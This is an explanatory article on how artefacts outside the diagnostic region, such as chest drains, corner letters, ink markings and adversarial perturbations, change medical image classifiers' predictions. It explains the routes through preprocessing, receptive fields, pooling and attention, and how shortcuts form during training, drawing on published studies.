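# Why small image artefacts outside the diagnostic region change medical image classifiers' predictions, and what interpretability explains

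## Classifiers, diagnostic regions and image artefacts

A medical image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes an X-ray, scan or photograph and returns a score for a disease. Developers train it on thousands of images already labelled with a diagnosis. The score can depend on any pixel in the image, including pixels that no doctor would examine, so a small object near the edge sometimes changes the prediction.

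Suppose a chest X-ray shows a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air has leaked into the space between the lung and the chest wall. According to *Chest X-ray Pneumothorax Segmentation Using EfficientNet-B4 Transfer Learning in a U-Net Architecture* (2025), the air typically appears as a sharp black region along the lung edge, without the usual vessel markings. The X-ray also shows a chest drain, which is a tube that lets the air out, and a letter "R" in the corner, which marks the patient's right side. Because the drain is so easy to see, a classifier can learn to detect the treatment instead of the disease, a risk that *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses as a test case. The letter is unrelated to the lungs. Yet erasing either the drain or the letter from the image file could change the classifier's output from "pneumothorax" to "no pneumothorax",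 even though the air is still there.

### From pixels to a diagnosis

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel, or three if it is in colour. Layers of arithmetic reduce the grid to a single number, the logit z, which is the classifier's raw score for the disease. The logit can be any real number, and the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^−z), converts it to a value between 0 and 1 that developers read as the probability of disease. A threshold then converts the probability to a yes or a no. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to z = 0. A screening clinic that prefers false alarms to missed cases might choose 0.2, which corresponds to a logit of about −1.4. A classifier for several diseases has one logit for each.

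The margin is the distance between the logit and the threshold. If erasing the drain lowers the logit by 0.6, an X-ray that started at 0.4 ends at −0.2, its probability falls from 0.60 to 0.45, and the diagnosis changes. An X-ray that started at 3.0 ends at 2.4, its probability falls from 0.95 to 0.92, and the diagnosis stays the same, even though erasing the drain changed both logits by the same amount. The number of changed diagnoses therefore depends on both how strongly an artefact acts and how close the images were to the threshold.

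Researchers often summarise a classifier by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because the AUC does not depend on a decision threshold, it is convenient for comparing classifiers but can hide some artefact effects. If a marker added 0.6 to the logit of every image, the ranking and the AUC would not change, but the classifier would label images previously just below the threshold as diseased.

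### What lies outside the diagnostic region

The diagnostic region is the part of the image that a clinician would use to make the diagnosis. Researchers usually mark it with a rectangular box or a mask that follows the outline of an organ or lesion. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) used lung masks for chest X-rays. For photographs of the back of the eye, they masked the optic disc, whose appearance helps doctors recognise glaucoma. They repeated their tests with boxes, partly because a mask's outline reveals the shape of whatever it hides.

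An out-of-region artefact is content outside the diagnostic region that is also not evidence of the disease. Content outside a mask can still be clinically relevant, so identifying these artefacts requires medical judgement as well as geometry. An enlarged heart lies largely outside a lung mask and is itself a diagnosis. Fluid around the lung collects in the pleural space, which a tight lung mask may leave out. A pneumothorax under pressure can push the heart and windpipe towards the opposite side of the chest, so their displacement is evidence of it even at some distance from the trapped air. On skin, redness and pigmentation around a lesion can support a diagnosis, and *Privileged Lesion-Context Relational Distillation for Mask-Free Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) warns that cropping to the lesion may discard such cues.

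Some measurements show how the usefulness of context depends on its distance from a lesion. In *Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation* (2024), a network that outlines lesions in brain scans scored a lesion higher when the image included the healthy tissue around it. The score levelled off at 12 to 15 millimetres from the lesion's border, and the network needed at least 7 millimetres to outline all 178 lesions correctly. *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions* (2026) uses microscope images to compare breast tissue within half a millimetre of each outlined lesion with tissue more than 2 millimetres from any outlined lesion. The nearby tissue separated the diagnoses better in seven of nine comparisons, but never as well as the lesion itself. That result is exploratory, and some of the "surrounding" tissue may have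 been diseased because the annotators had not outlined every lesion.

Legitimate context does not fully explain the classifiers' performance, however. Sourget and colleagues gave a radiology resident chest X-rays with the lungs removed, by mask or by box. The resident found two of the 35 cases of the conditions under study, one of them an enlarged heart in an image where the heart was still visible. A single reader without patient histories is a weak benchmark, but the classifiers in the same study ranked such images well above chance. They were probably using something that a doctor would not.

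### Three reasons for a changed prediction

If the content really is an artefact, it may change the prediction because the classifier learned it as a shortcut, because the classifier is sensitive to it in a way that no visible feature explains, or because it makes the image unlike anything in the training data.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease. Besides drains, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists surgical skin markings and the left and right letters on X-rays as known examples. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) explains why ordinary training favours shortcuts. A calibrated classifier's probabilities match real frequencies, so 70 percent of the images with a score of 0.7 are diseased. Training tends to produce calibration within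 each group of images that the network can distinguish, here those with a drain and those without. If 75 percent of training images with a drain show a pneumothorax, and 25 percent of those without, calibration within each group requires average scores of 0.75 and 0.25. Where the lungs provide equal evidence, the drain alone then raises the score by about 2.2 on the logit scale. This difference is correct at the hospital that supplied the data, but becomes an error when drain and disease no longer go together. On a balanced test set, Kina and Petersen's classifier was overconfident for patients with a drain and underconfident for those without, who include patients whose pneumothorax nobody has yet found.

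Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, isolated the role of the training data. They trained one pneumothorax classifier on clean X-rays and another on X-rays in which a small square in a fixed place was perfectly correlated with the label. They then tested both on images where the square was equally common among the sick and the healthy. They measured the gap in true-positive rate, the share of diseased images that the classifier detects, between images that fitted the training pattern and images that broke it. The gap was 0.020 for the classifier trained on clean X-rays and 1.000 for the one trained with the square, meaning that the latter detected every pneumothorax in one group of images and none in the other. The square was the same in both tests, so its effect on predictions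 came from the training data.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to an image x, computed so that the classifier gives the altered image x + δ the wrong class. The definition in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also limits the distance between the original and altered images to at most ε, which keeps the change hard to see. For an out-of-region perturbation, δ must also be zero everywhere inside the diagnostic region.

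The history of fooling classifiers starts with email spammers, who added harmless words to their messages to get past filters. Long afterwards, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a barely perceptible change to a picture could make a deep network misclassify it. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the weakness to the largely linear way networks add up their inputs, so thousands of tiny changes that each push towards an error together cause a large change in the output. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, later attributed it to non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label on new images but that a very small change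 to the pixels can reverse.

In April 2018, Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizability vs. Robustness*, used adversarial examples to test networks for skin lesions and brain scans. The same month, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, attacked three classifiers they had built from a standard network, ResNet-50, for pneumothorax, melanoma and diabetic damage to the retina. They were worried about fraud, since a doctor or an insurer could profit from an image that forced the desired diagnosis.

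Finlayson and colleagues reduced their pneumothorax classifier's accuracy from 94.9 percent to zero by adding faint noise to the images, and did the same with visible patches optimised for the purpose. Control patches made from ordinary X-rays left accuracy at 92.1 percent but lowered the AUC from 0.937 to 0.539, so they were not harmless either. (Accuracy can stay high while the AUC falls when most test images are healthy.) The noise covered the whole image, including the lungs, and the optimised patches were meant to work at any location. The study therefore showed that medical classifiers are vulnerable, but not that altering pixels outside the diagnostic region is enough to change their predictions.

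The remaining possibility is that the artefact is new to the network. In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) trained skin and breast-ultrasound classifiers only on images without rulers or written annotations, then tested them on 478 images that had them. They also tested a copy of each image in which they had covered the artefact with pixels from elsewhere in the image. Covering the artefact made some correct diagnoses wrong and some wrong ones correct. The artefact sometimes raised a classifier's confidence, even though it was unfamiliar. Anthony and Kamnitsas suggest that an unfamiliar object can happen to resemble a pattern associated with one class in training.

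Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* that skin classifiers trained on images without ink markings lost 20 percentage points of accuracy on images with purple ink and 9 on images with black ink. The inked images were different photographs from the ink-free ones, so harder lesions may explain part of the loss. The 2024 study avoids that problem by comparing images with edited copies of themselves.

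An unfamiliar artefact does not necessarily worsen a classifier's performance. Boland and colleagues trained a network on clean images, and its AUC was 0.755 when the test images contained squares and 0.754 when they did not. Noise spread over the whole image lowered the AUC to 0.709. They suspect that the noise destroyed useful texture. If so, it removed evidence as well as adding something unfamiliar.

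### Telling the reasons apart

*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) distinguishes between a correlation in the data, a cue that can be decoded from the network's internal representation, and a cue that the prediction relies on. Testing reliance requires changing the cue while keeping the clinical content fixed, so the natural starting point is a pair of images that differ only in the artefact. If the logit differs between the two images, the artefact influenced it, but the comparison does not explain why.

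Finding out why an artefact changes a prediction requires going back to the training data. If the artefact is a shortcut, it should push the logit towards the class it accompanied in training, and this effect should largely disappear in a network retrained on data where the artefact is absent or equally common in both classes. If the artefact changes the prediction because it is novel, the training images will contain nothing like it, and adding it to images of both classes before retraining should weaken the effect. If the artefact is an adversarial perturbation, its effect depends on the exact arrangement of pixel values, so random noise of the same strength in the same place should change the prediction far less.

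Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, developed a finer test for perturbations. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and checked whether the perturbation also changed the copies' average output. If it did, it had probably altered a pattern that predicts the label in the data. Otherwise, it exploited a flaw specific to the attacked network's weights, which they call an adversarial bug. Random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes often undid the effect of bugs. After these changes, about 86 percent of images with perturbations built not to transfer to other networks returned to their original class, compared with 4.5 percent for a standard attack. The experiments used small everyday images, not medical ones, and there is probably no sharp boundary between the two kinds of perturbation.

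Real artefacts can be hard to sort this way. A shortcut may be invisible to people, which makes it much like a non-robust feature. Artefacts also occur together. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) studied the image half of a vision-language model, a network that learns from images and medical text. In one of their datasets, the X-rays from one manufacturer's machines had an "R" in the corner. The confidence curves for pneumothorax looked like those of a shortcut, but Pedersen and colleagues could not tell whether the shortcut was the letter or the machine's characteristic noise.

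### Explaining a model and explaining a disease

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that explanation methods, by default, identify what in the image produced the model's output, rather than what disease the patient has and how it came about. Vendors still commonly market these methods for decisions about the world.

CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, an essay from a British research hub on causality in healthcare, describes a classifier that correctly reported a brain tumour, but an explanation tool named ReX highlighted the patient's eyeball. Nobody would conclude that the eyeball caused the tumour, but if the classifier relied on the eyeball, the explanation is correct and a highlight over the tumour would have been false. Confusing the cause of a prediction with a causal relationship in the patient is harder to notice when the feature is medically plausible. For example, a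 clinician told that low blood pressure contributed most to a prediction of sepsis may conclude that sepsis has lowered this patient's blood pressure, which the explanation does not establish.

The same choice arises in attribution, the assignment of credit for a prediction to parts of the input. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right method depends on whether one wants an attribution that is true to the model or to the data. For example, a hospital's corner letter might appear on exactly those X-rays that show a drain, while the classifier uses only the drain. An attribution true to the data can credit the letter, because the letter predicts the output, whereas one true to the model gives it no credit, because erasing the letter doesn't change the output. Someone who asks why an artefact changed a diagnosis needs the attribution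 that is true to the model, even when the features the model uses make no medical sense.

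## How pixels outside the region reach the prediction

A change in one corner of an image can affect the logit through preprocessing, through convolution, which combines neighbouring positions, and through pooling or attention, which combine distant ones.

### Resizing and intensity scaling

Most classifiers need a smaller image than the one the hospital stores. If a program shrinks an X-ray from 2,016 pixels wide to 224 by averaging each 9 by 9 block into one pixel, a corner letter 90 pixels wide becomes 10 pixels wide and stays in the corner. Independent noise in the original pixels falls to about a ninth of its strength, because the noise in the 81 averaged pixels partly cancels. Resizing therefore weakens fine artefacts more than coarse ones, but moves neither towards the lesion.

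Intensity scaling can let an artefact outside a lesion change the pixel values inside it. Developers rescale brightness so that all images have similar ranges of values. Dividing every pixel by 255, the largest value in an 8-bit image, treats each pixel separately. Min–max scaling instead uses the darkest and brightest pixels of the whole image: x′ = (x − min)/(max − min). If the darkest pixel is 0, the brightest is 200 and a pixel in the lesion is 100, the lesion pixel becomes 0.50. If the image also has a white letter of brightness 255 in the corner, the same pixel becomes 100/255, or 0.39. The contrast between the lesion and the surrounding tissue shrinks by the same proportion, more than a fifth.

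Standardisation, which subtracts the image's mean brightness and divides by its standard deviation, has a similar but usually weaker effect. In an image with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.20, painting 1% of the pixels white lowers the standardised value of a lesion pixel of 0.60 from 1.00 to 0.93. Developers can make min–max scaling less sensitive by using the 99th percentile of brightness as the upper limit, because a letter covering 0.5% of the image barely changes it.

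Whether this route exists depends on how the software preprocesses images. In *MedicalPatchNet*, Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2025) scaled their chest X-rays to values between 0 and 1 and did not standardise images individually. Researchers who test for artefacts also have to add the marker before scaling. If they add it afterwards, the lesion's values stay fixed and the test misses an effect that the marker would have in a hospital.

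### Convolution and receptive fields

A convolutional network passes the image through layers of small filters. A 3 by 3 filter computes each output value from a 3 by 3 block of the layer below, and the network applies the same filter at every position. The output is a grid, called a feature map, that roughly keeps the layout of the image.

A cell's receptive field is the part of the input image that can affect it. After one layer of 3 by 3 filters, the field is 3 pixels wide. After two layers it is 5 pixels wide, because a cell in the second layer depends on three neighbouring cells in each direction, and their fields overlap. The field grows faster if a layer has a stride above 1, meaning that its filter skips positions. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the general formula:

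r₀ = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) × (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₗ₋₁)

Here r₀ is the width of the receptive field in the input image, kₗ is the kernel width of layer l, and the s terms are the strides of the layers before layer l. If the first of two layers with 3-pixel-wide kernels has a stride of 2, the receptive field is 1 + 2 + (2 × 2) = 7 pixels wide.

In deep networks the receptive fields become very large. Araujo and colleagues calculated that the fields of the final cells are 212 pixels wide in VGG-16 (2014), 483 in ResNet-50 (2015) and 3,039 in Inception-ResNet-v2 (2016). The final cells of ResNet-50 are 32 pixels apart, so a 224 by 224 pixel image produces a 7 by 7 grid of cells. By their formulas, the field of the top-left cell extends to pixel 243, past the far edge of the image, so a label in the bottom-right corner can affect every cell in the grid. In VGG-16 the field of the top-left cell ends at pixel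 121, just past the middle, but later layers combine all the cells, so the label can still affect the prediction.

Larger images need deeper networks for the receptive field to cover the whole image. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2025), a study of medical image reconstruction, used networks of different depths on images 640 pixels wide. The receptive field was 49 pixels wide in the shallowest network and 331 pixels wide at a depth setting of three. It exceeded the image only at a depth setting of four, where any pixel could interact with any other.

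The theoretical field shows which pixels can affect a cell, but not how strongly. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured this strength by the gradient ∂y/∂x, the rate at which the cell's value y changes with a pixel's brightness x. Pixels near the centre have more influence because more paths connect them to the cell. Along one dimension, two layers of 3-pixel filters connect five pixels to an output cell by 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 paths. With more layers, the numbers of paths approach a bell curve.

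For n layers of equally weighted filters k pixels wide, the standard deviation of this curve is √(n(k² − 1)/12). Twenty layers of 3-pixel filters have a theoretical field 41 pixels wide, but a standard deviation of only 3.7 pixels. The theoretical width grows in proportion to n and the effective width in proportion to √n, so the effective field becomes a smaller share of the theoretical one as layers are added. Training widens the effective field. In a network that outlined objects in street scenes, Luo and colleagues found that it grew from about 100 to 150 pixels across, compared with a theoretical width of 505. Researchers still use this measure, and *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026) applied it to ResNet-50 on 5,000 everyday photographs.

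An ordinary corner label should therefore act mainly through the cells nearest to it. But a low average gradient does not rule out a strong effect from a pattern designed to produce one. *PatchGuard* (2020), which proposes a defence against adversarial patches, examined each of ResNet-50's final cells separately on everyday photographs. The share of cells favouring a wrong class rose from 59.9% without a patch to 84.4% with a designed patch over 3% of the pixels. The patch changed the outcome in many cells whose centres it did not cover.

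### Global average pooling

The network still has to turn its grid of cells into one logit. Many convolutional networks average each feature over all positions (global average pooling), then take a weighted sum of the averages. Because both steps are linear, *PatchGuard* points out, computing a local logit for each cell and averaging those gives the same result.

Suppose that the final map has 49 cells and the logit is their mean minus 0.5. Four cells over the lesion score 10 and the others score 0:

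z = (4 × 10)/49 − 0.5 = 0.316

With a threshold of 0, the classifier reports the disease. Now an artefact gives one corner cell a score of −20:

z = (40 − 20)/49 − 0.5 = −0.092

The four lesion cells still score 10, but the probability of disease falls from 0.58 to 0.48. The original probability was close enough to the decision threshold that this small drop changes the diagnosis to "no disease".

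Average pooling gives every cell the same weight, here 1/49, wherever the cell lies. It also places no limit on a cell's score, so one extreme value can cancel several moderate ones. *PatchGuard* found that adversarial patches tend to create such extreme values for the wrong class.

The example simplifies real networks in several ways. A real final map has hundreds or thousands of features per cell, so each score here stands for a weighted sum of them, and healthy cells rarely score exactly 0. Most importantly, the artefact in the example affects only the corner cell, whereas in ResNet-50 each cell can depend on most or all of the image, so the artefact could instead weaken the lesion cells. If it lowered their scores from 10 to 6 and left the corner cell at 0, the logit would be 24/49 − 0.5 = −0.010, and the diagnosis would again change. A cell's low score therefore does not prove that the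 cause lies in that part of the image, so a low score over the lesion may not mean that the lesion looks mild.

Wienholt and colleagues built a classifier in which the example's assumption holds. MedicalPatchNet divides a chest X-ray of 512 by 512 pixels into 64 square patches, runs the same network on each patch separately and averages the 64 logits. A corner letter can therefore change only the logits of the patches that contain it. The mean AUC for ten findings was 0.907, compared with 0.908 for the same type of network applied to the whole image. Over all 14 labels, the means were 0.902 and 0.911, with the clearest drop for pneumonia. Classifying most of these labels therefore seems to require little interaction between distant parts of the image. Wienholt and colleagues expect the design to do worse on conditions such as pulmonary congestion, where a doctor considers an enlarged heart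 together with changes in both lungs.

A classifier that scores each patch separately can still learn shortcuts. In one X-ray that MedicalPatchNet wrongly labelled as pneumothorax, the high-scoring patches followed a chest tube. The design limits an artefact's direct effect to the patches that contain it and makes its contribution visible, but those patches still count towards the average.

Taking the maximum instead of the mean would change which artefacts matter. In the 49-cell example, a corner score of −20 would have no effect on the maximum, but a score of +20 would be enough on its own to produce a diagnosis in a healthy image. Networks also pool over small neighbourhoods in their earlier layers, and the evidence is mixed on which method is better there. In *Vulnerability Analysis of Chest X-Ray Image Classification Against Adversarial Attacks*, Asgari Taghanaki, Das and Hamarneh (2018)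 replaced maximum pooling with average pooling inside two chest X-ray networks. Under random noise, accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.48 in one network and fell from 0.32 to 0.14 in the other.

### Attention in vision transformers

A vision transformer connects distant parts of an image more directly. It divides the image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and represents each as a list of numbers called a token. At that patch size, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patch tokens. Many transformers add a class token, which belongs to no patch and collects the information for the final prediction.

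In each attention layer, every token receives a weighted sum of information from all tokens. The network computes a score for each pair of tokens, and the softmax function turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. A corner patch can therefore affect a lesion patch or the class token in a single layer, however far apart they are.

Attention weights depend on the image, unlike the fixed weights in average pooling. If all 196 patches have a score of 0, each receives a weight of 1/196, or 0.5%. If one patch's score rises to 5, its weight becomes e⁵/(195 + e⁵), or 43%. An artefact can thus change both the information in its patch and the patch's weight.

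Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, compared transformers with ResNets of similar size, training both in the same way on everyday photographs. When they blurred patches or damaged them in other common ways, the transformers gave those patches less attention and made fewer errors than the ResNets. Patches designed to mislead attracted the transformers' attention, and the transformers then made more errors than the ResNets. These designed patches worked best on ResNets near the centre of the image, as the effective receptive field would suggest, but worked about equally well on transformers everywhere, including in the corners.

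Attention can also focus on ordinary hospital markings. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) traced this behaviour in chest X-ray classifiers to a single attention head, one of several units in a layer that each compute their own weights. The head responded to contrast in the corners and gave high weight to annotation text. The pattern appeared in two datasets and three architectures, and an intervention on the network confirmed the head's role.

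After several layers, a background token also contains information from elsewhere in the image, so a high weight on it does not prove that the pixels underneath it matter. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) ranked the patches of everyday photographs by how closely their final tokens resembled the class token. Most of the top-ranked patches were background. Hiding the top-ranked half of the patches in the input image did not reduce accuracy, but hiding the lowest-ranked patches reduced it sharply. The background tokens had apparently absorbed information about the main object, while their own pixels contributed little.

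Shi and colleagues reduced this mixing by confining attention in every layer of a small transformer to local windows. The highest-ranked patch then lay inside the object's box in 59.8% of images, up from 50.1%, but classification accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%. The long-range connections that let an artefact affect distant tokens also help the network recognise objects.

In *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026) tracked attention between the class token and image patches across the layers of the transformer DINOv2, using 100 everyday photographs. In the final layer, the class token gave 41.5% of its attention to patches containing foreground objects and 50.7% to background patches. More than half of the background share, 28.6% of the total, went to outlier patches that each received more attention than any foreground patch.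 These outliers had attended heavily to the class token around layers 13 to 15, several layers before the class token began to concentrate on them. Blocking patches from receiving information from the class token reduced the outliers' share of its attention from 28.6% to 11.5%.

The experiment shows that information can pass from an object to the class token, then to a background patch, and back again. An artefact's information can presumably reach the tokens over a lesion the same way, but neither study tested medical images.

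### How far a small change can move the logit

The gradient makes it possible to add up the effects of many small pixel changes without following each route. Let gᵢ be the rate at which the logit z changes with the brightness of pixel i, and let δᵢ be the change in that pixel. For small changes,

z(x + δ) ≈ z(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ

In an out-of-region perturbation limited to ε per pixel, each outside pixel can contribute at most ε|gᵢ|, so the total change in the logit satisfies

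|Δz| ≤ ε Σ |gᵢ|, with the sum taken over the pixels outside the region.

The change reaches this limit if every outside pixel moves by the full ε and all the moves push the logit in the same direction. Each δᵢ must have the same sign as gᵢ to raise the logit and the opposite sign to lower it. The fast gradient sign method applies this rule to every pixel in an image. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) tested the method on medical classifiers in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*.

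A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels. Suppose 10% of them lie in the diagnostic region, and the mean absolute gradient is 0.10 inside the region and 0.02 outside it. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, and ε is 1/255, one step on the usual 8-bit scale.

| | Inside the region | Outside the region |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 5,018 | 45,158 |
| Mean absolute gradient | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Largest change in the logit | 1.97 | 3.54 |
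| Standard deviation with random signs | 0.028 | 0.017 |

Each outside pixel has only a fifth of the influence of an inside pixel, but there are nine times as many outside pixels. With that many more pixels, the outside limit is larger than the inside limit whenever the mean gradient outside exceeds a ninth of the mean gradient inside. A change of 3.54 would be enough to reverse even a confident diagnosis with a logit of 3.0.

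Accidental noise has a much smaller effect, because most of the contributions cancel when each outside pixel changes by +ε or −ε at random. If every outside gradient has a size of 0.02, the standard deviation of the total is ε × 0.02 × √45,158, or about 0.017. The designed change has an effect about 210 times as large, although both alter every pixel by the same amount and would look equally faint. Under random noise, the pixels inside the region also have a greater total effect than those outside, because the sum grows only with the square root of the number of pixels.

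Results on chest X-rays fit this reasoning. On 200 test images, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues found that changing a single pixel never fooled either of their networks, while changes computed from the gradient almost always did. Random noise also caused errors, but usually only when it was plainly visible. All these changes could fall anywhere in the image, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of pixels outside the lesion.

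The gradients in the worked example are illustrative, and the limit applies to the linear approximation rather than to the network itself. The gradients change as the pixels change, so the true change in the logit can be smaller or larger. A pixel that is already black cannot become darker, so pixels in the black borders of many medical images can change less than the formula allows. The gradient also has to be taken with respect to the image before intensity scaling, or it will omit the effect of outside pixels on the lesion's scaled values.

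The linear approximation is least reliable for a visible marker, which changes few pixels by a large amount, because the gradient at the starting image poorly predicts the effect of such a large change. A white letter might brighten 225 dark pixels by 0.8 each. If the gradients at those pixels were all 0.02 with the same sign, the linear estimate would be 3.6, about the same as for the faint designed change. In practice, the gradients under a letter have mixed signs unless the network has learned to respond to it.

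### A corner marker that corrupted a retinal mask

The gradient can miss a route completely if the software applies a hard threshold. A very small change to a dark pixel leaves it below the threshold and has no measured effect, whereas a white marker crosses the threshold. *Look at What Matters* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of this in a system that grades diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes.

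Photographs of the back of the eye show a round, bright retina on a black background. The system compares each cell of its feature maps with learned lesion patterns and computes the grade only from the strongest matches within the visible retina. This restriction should have excluded anything in the corners. The initial mask used to mark the retina included every location where the red value exceeded 25 on a scale of 0 to 255.

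Zhang and colleagues trained the system on images in which a white corner marker correlated with disease severity. The marker was bright enough to pass the red threshold, so it counted as retina in the mask. The mask included 69.6% of the cells in the marker's region when the marker was present, compared with 0.3% when it was absent. The system then used the included corner cells to calculate the grade. Adding the marker changed the predicted grade for 58.9% of test images in one dataset and 76.8% in another.

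Zhang and colleagues corrected the mask by keeping only its largest connected region. The retina forms one large disc and the marker is a separate patch, so this step removes the marker from the mask. The share of changed grades fell to 0.3% in both datasets. Both tests used the same trained weights and the same marked images, and only the mask differed. When they instead took the mask from an unmarked copy of each image, again only 0.3% of grades changed. The marker therefore affected the prediction mainly by corrupting the mask.

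The marker's effect spread only slightly through the network itself. In cells away from the marker, the lesion responses changed by at most 0.004% in the fine feature map and 2.36% in the coarse one. A larger change would be expected in the coarse map because its cells come from deeper layers and depend on wider areas of the image. The network, Swin-T, restricts attention to local windows, which probably helped keep the effect small.

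The correction works only for markers that are separate from the retina. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the training and testing with a marker inside the visible retina, the marker changed the grade in 52.2% of images in the first dataset and 48.2% in the second. The correction also does not help classifiers that do not depend on such a mask. In an ordinary classifier built on the same network, the corner marker changed about a quarter of the grades.

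## Artefacts that classifiers learn from their training data

Zhang and colleagues made the corner marker on retinal photographs correlate with severe disease in the training images, so the marker changed the predicted grade. Such correlations arise unintentionally in hospital data because doctors treat sick patients, hospitals use different equipment and staff follow local habits, all of which leave visible traces in the images.

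### How a shortcut forms

In a causal graph, arrows run from causes to their effects. In the graph for pneumothorax, one arrow runs from the disease to the black region along the lung edge, which is the evidence a radiologist looks for. Another runs from the disease to the decision to insert a drain, which then appears as a white line on the X-ray. The disease also leads to the radiologist's report, which commonly supplies the training label. The drain and the label therefore tend to occur together, although neither causes the other.

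The hospital determines the style of the letter in an image's corner and the noise of the scanner. It also affects how many of the patients are ill, since an intensive care unit receives sicker people than an outpatient clinic. The letter can therefore predict the disease even though neither directly causes the other. Ink on the skin results from a doctor's suspicion. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* mentions the risk that clinicians outline the more suspicious-looking lesions, which would make ink a predictor of melanoma.

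Some of these links no longer hold when the setting changes. A drain appears only after treatment, so an emergency department that X-rays patients on arrival will see many collapsed lungs without one. The air between the lung and the chest wall that indicates a collapsed lung looks much the same in every hospital.

Training cannot distinguish between the two kinds of link, because it only changes the network's weights to lower the average loss. The usual loss for one image is −ln p if the patient is sick and −ln(1 − p) if the patient is healthy, where p is the predicted probability of disease. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 training X-rays show a pneumothorax. A drain is present in 375 of these and in 125 of the others. Suppose also that the signs in the lungs point to the right diagnosis for 80% of the patients in each of the four groups. The lowest loss the network can reach depends on the evidence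 it uses:

| Evidence used | Lowest average loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.693 |
| Drain only | 0.562 |
| Lungs only | 0.500 |
| Lungs and drain | 0.415 |

A chest drain is weaker evidence than the lungs, but a network that already uses the lungs still lowers its training loss by also using the drain, unless the lungs alone settle every case. Diagnostic features in medical images are rarely that conclusive, and *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) gives this uncertainty as a reason why shortcuts are so effective in medical imaging.

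A shortcut can also make the network learn the disease itself more slowly. With this loss, each image's effect on the weights is proportional to its error, the difference between p and the correct answer of 1 or 0. At the start, when p is 0.5 for every patient, the errors of the 500 sick patients add up to 250. Once the network has learned to use only the drain, it gives sick patients a probability of 0.75 if they have a drain and 0.25 if they don't. Their errors now add up to 375 × 0.25 + 125 × 0.75 = 187.5, so the training signal for learning signs in the lungs is a quarter weaker. If 475 of the sick patients and only 25 of the healthy ones had a drain, the total would fall to 47.5.

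Ordinary validation does not reveal the problem, because developers usually test on images set aside from their own data, and those images contain the same correlation.

### Chest drains

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) found the drain shortcut by looking at a classifier's mistakes. A radiologist reviewed examples of errors made by a ready-made network for ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Many of the pneumothoraces the network had missed had no drain. The radiologist then checked every pneumothorax in the test set for a visible drain, and 80% had one.

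The AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a chest drain, which treats the condition, and 0.77 for cases without one. The overall figure therefore mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. An untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, so the classifier performed worst on the patients for whom a warning would be most useful. A simple clustering of the network's internal features produced a similar division without using the radiologist's labels. Drains appeared in 84% of the pneumothoraces in a cluster with few errors and 17% of those in a cluster with many.

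The network could do better on patients with drains even if it used only the lungs, because doctors are more likely to drain a large pneumothorax than a small one, and a large one is easier to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) also included people without a pneumothorax. In two datasets and in both sexes, the classifier gave higher pneumothorax scores when a drain was present, whether or not the patient had the disease. The size of the pneumothorax cannot explain higher scores in people who have none, although patients with drains may also differ in other ways.

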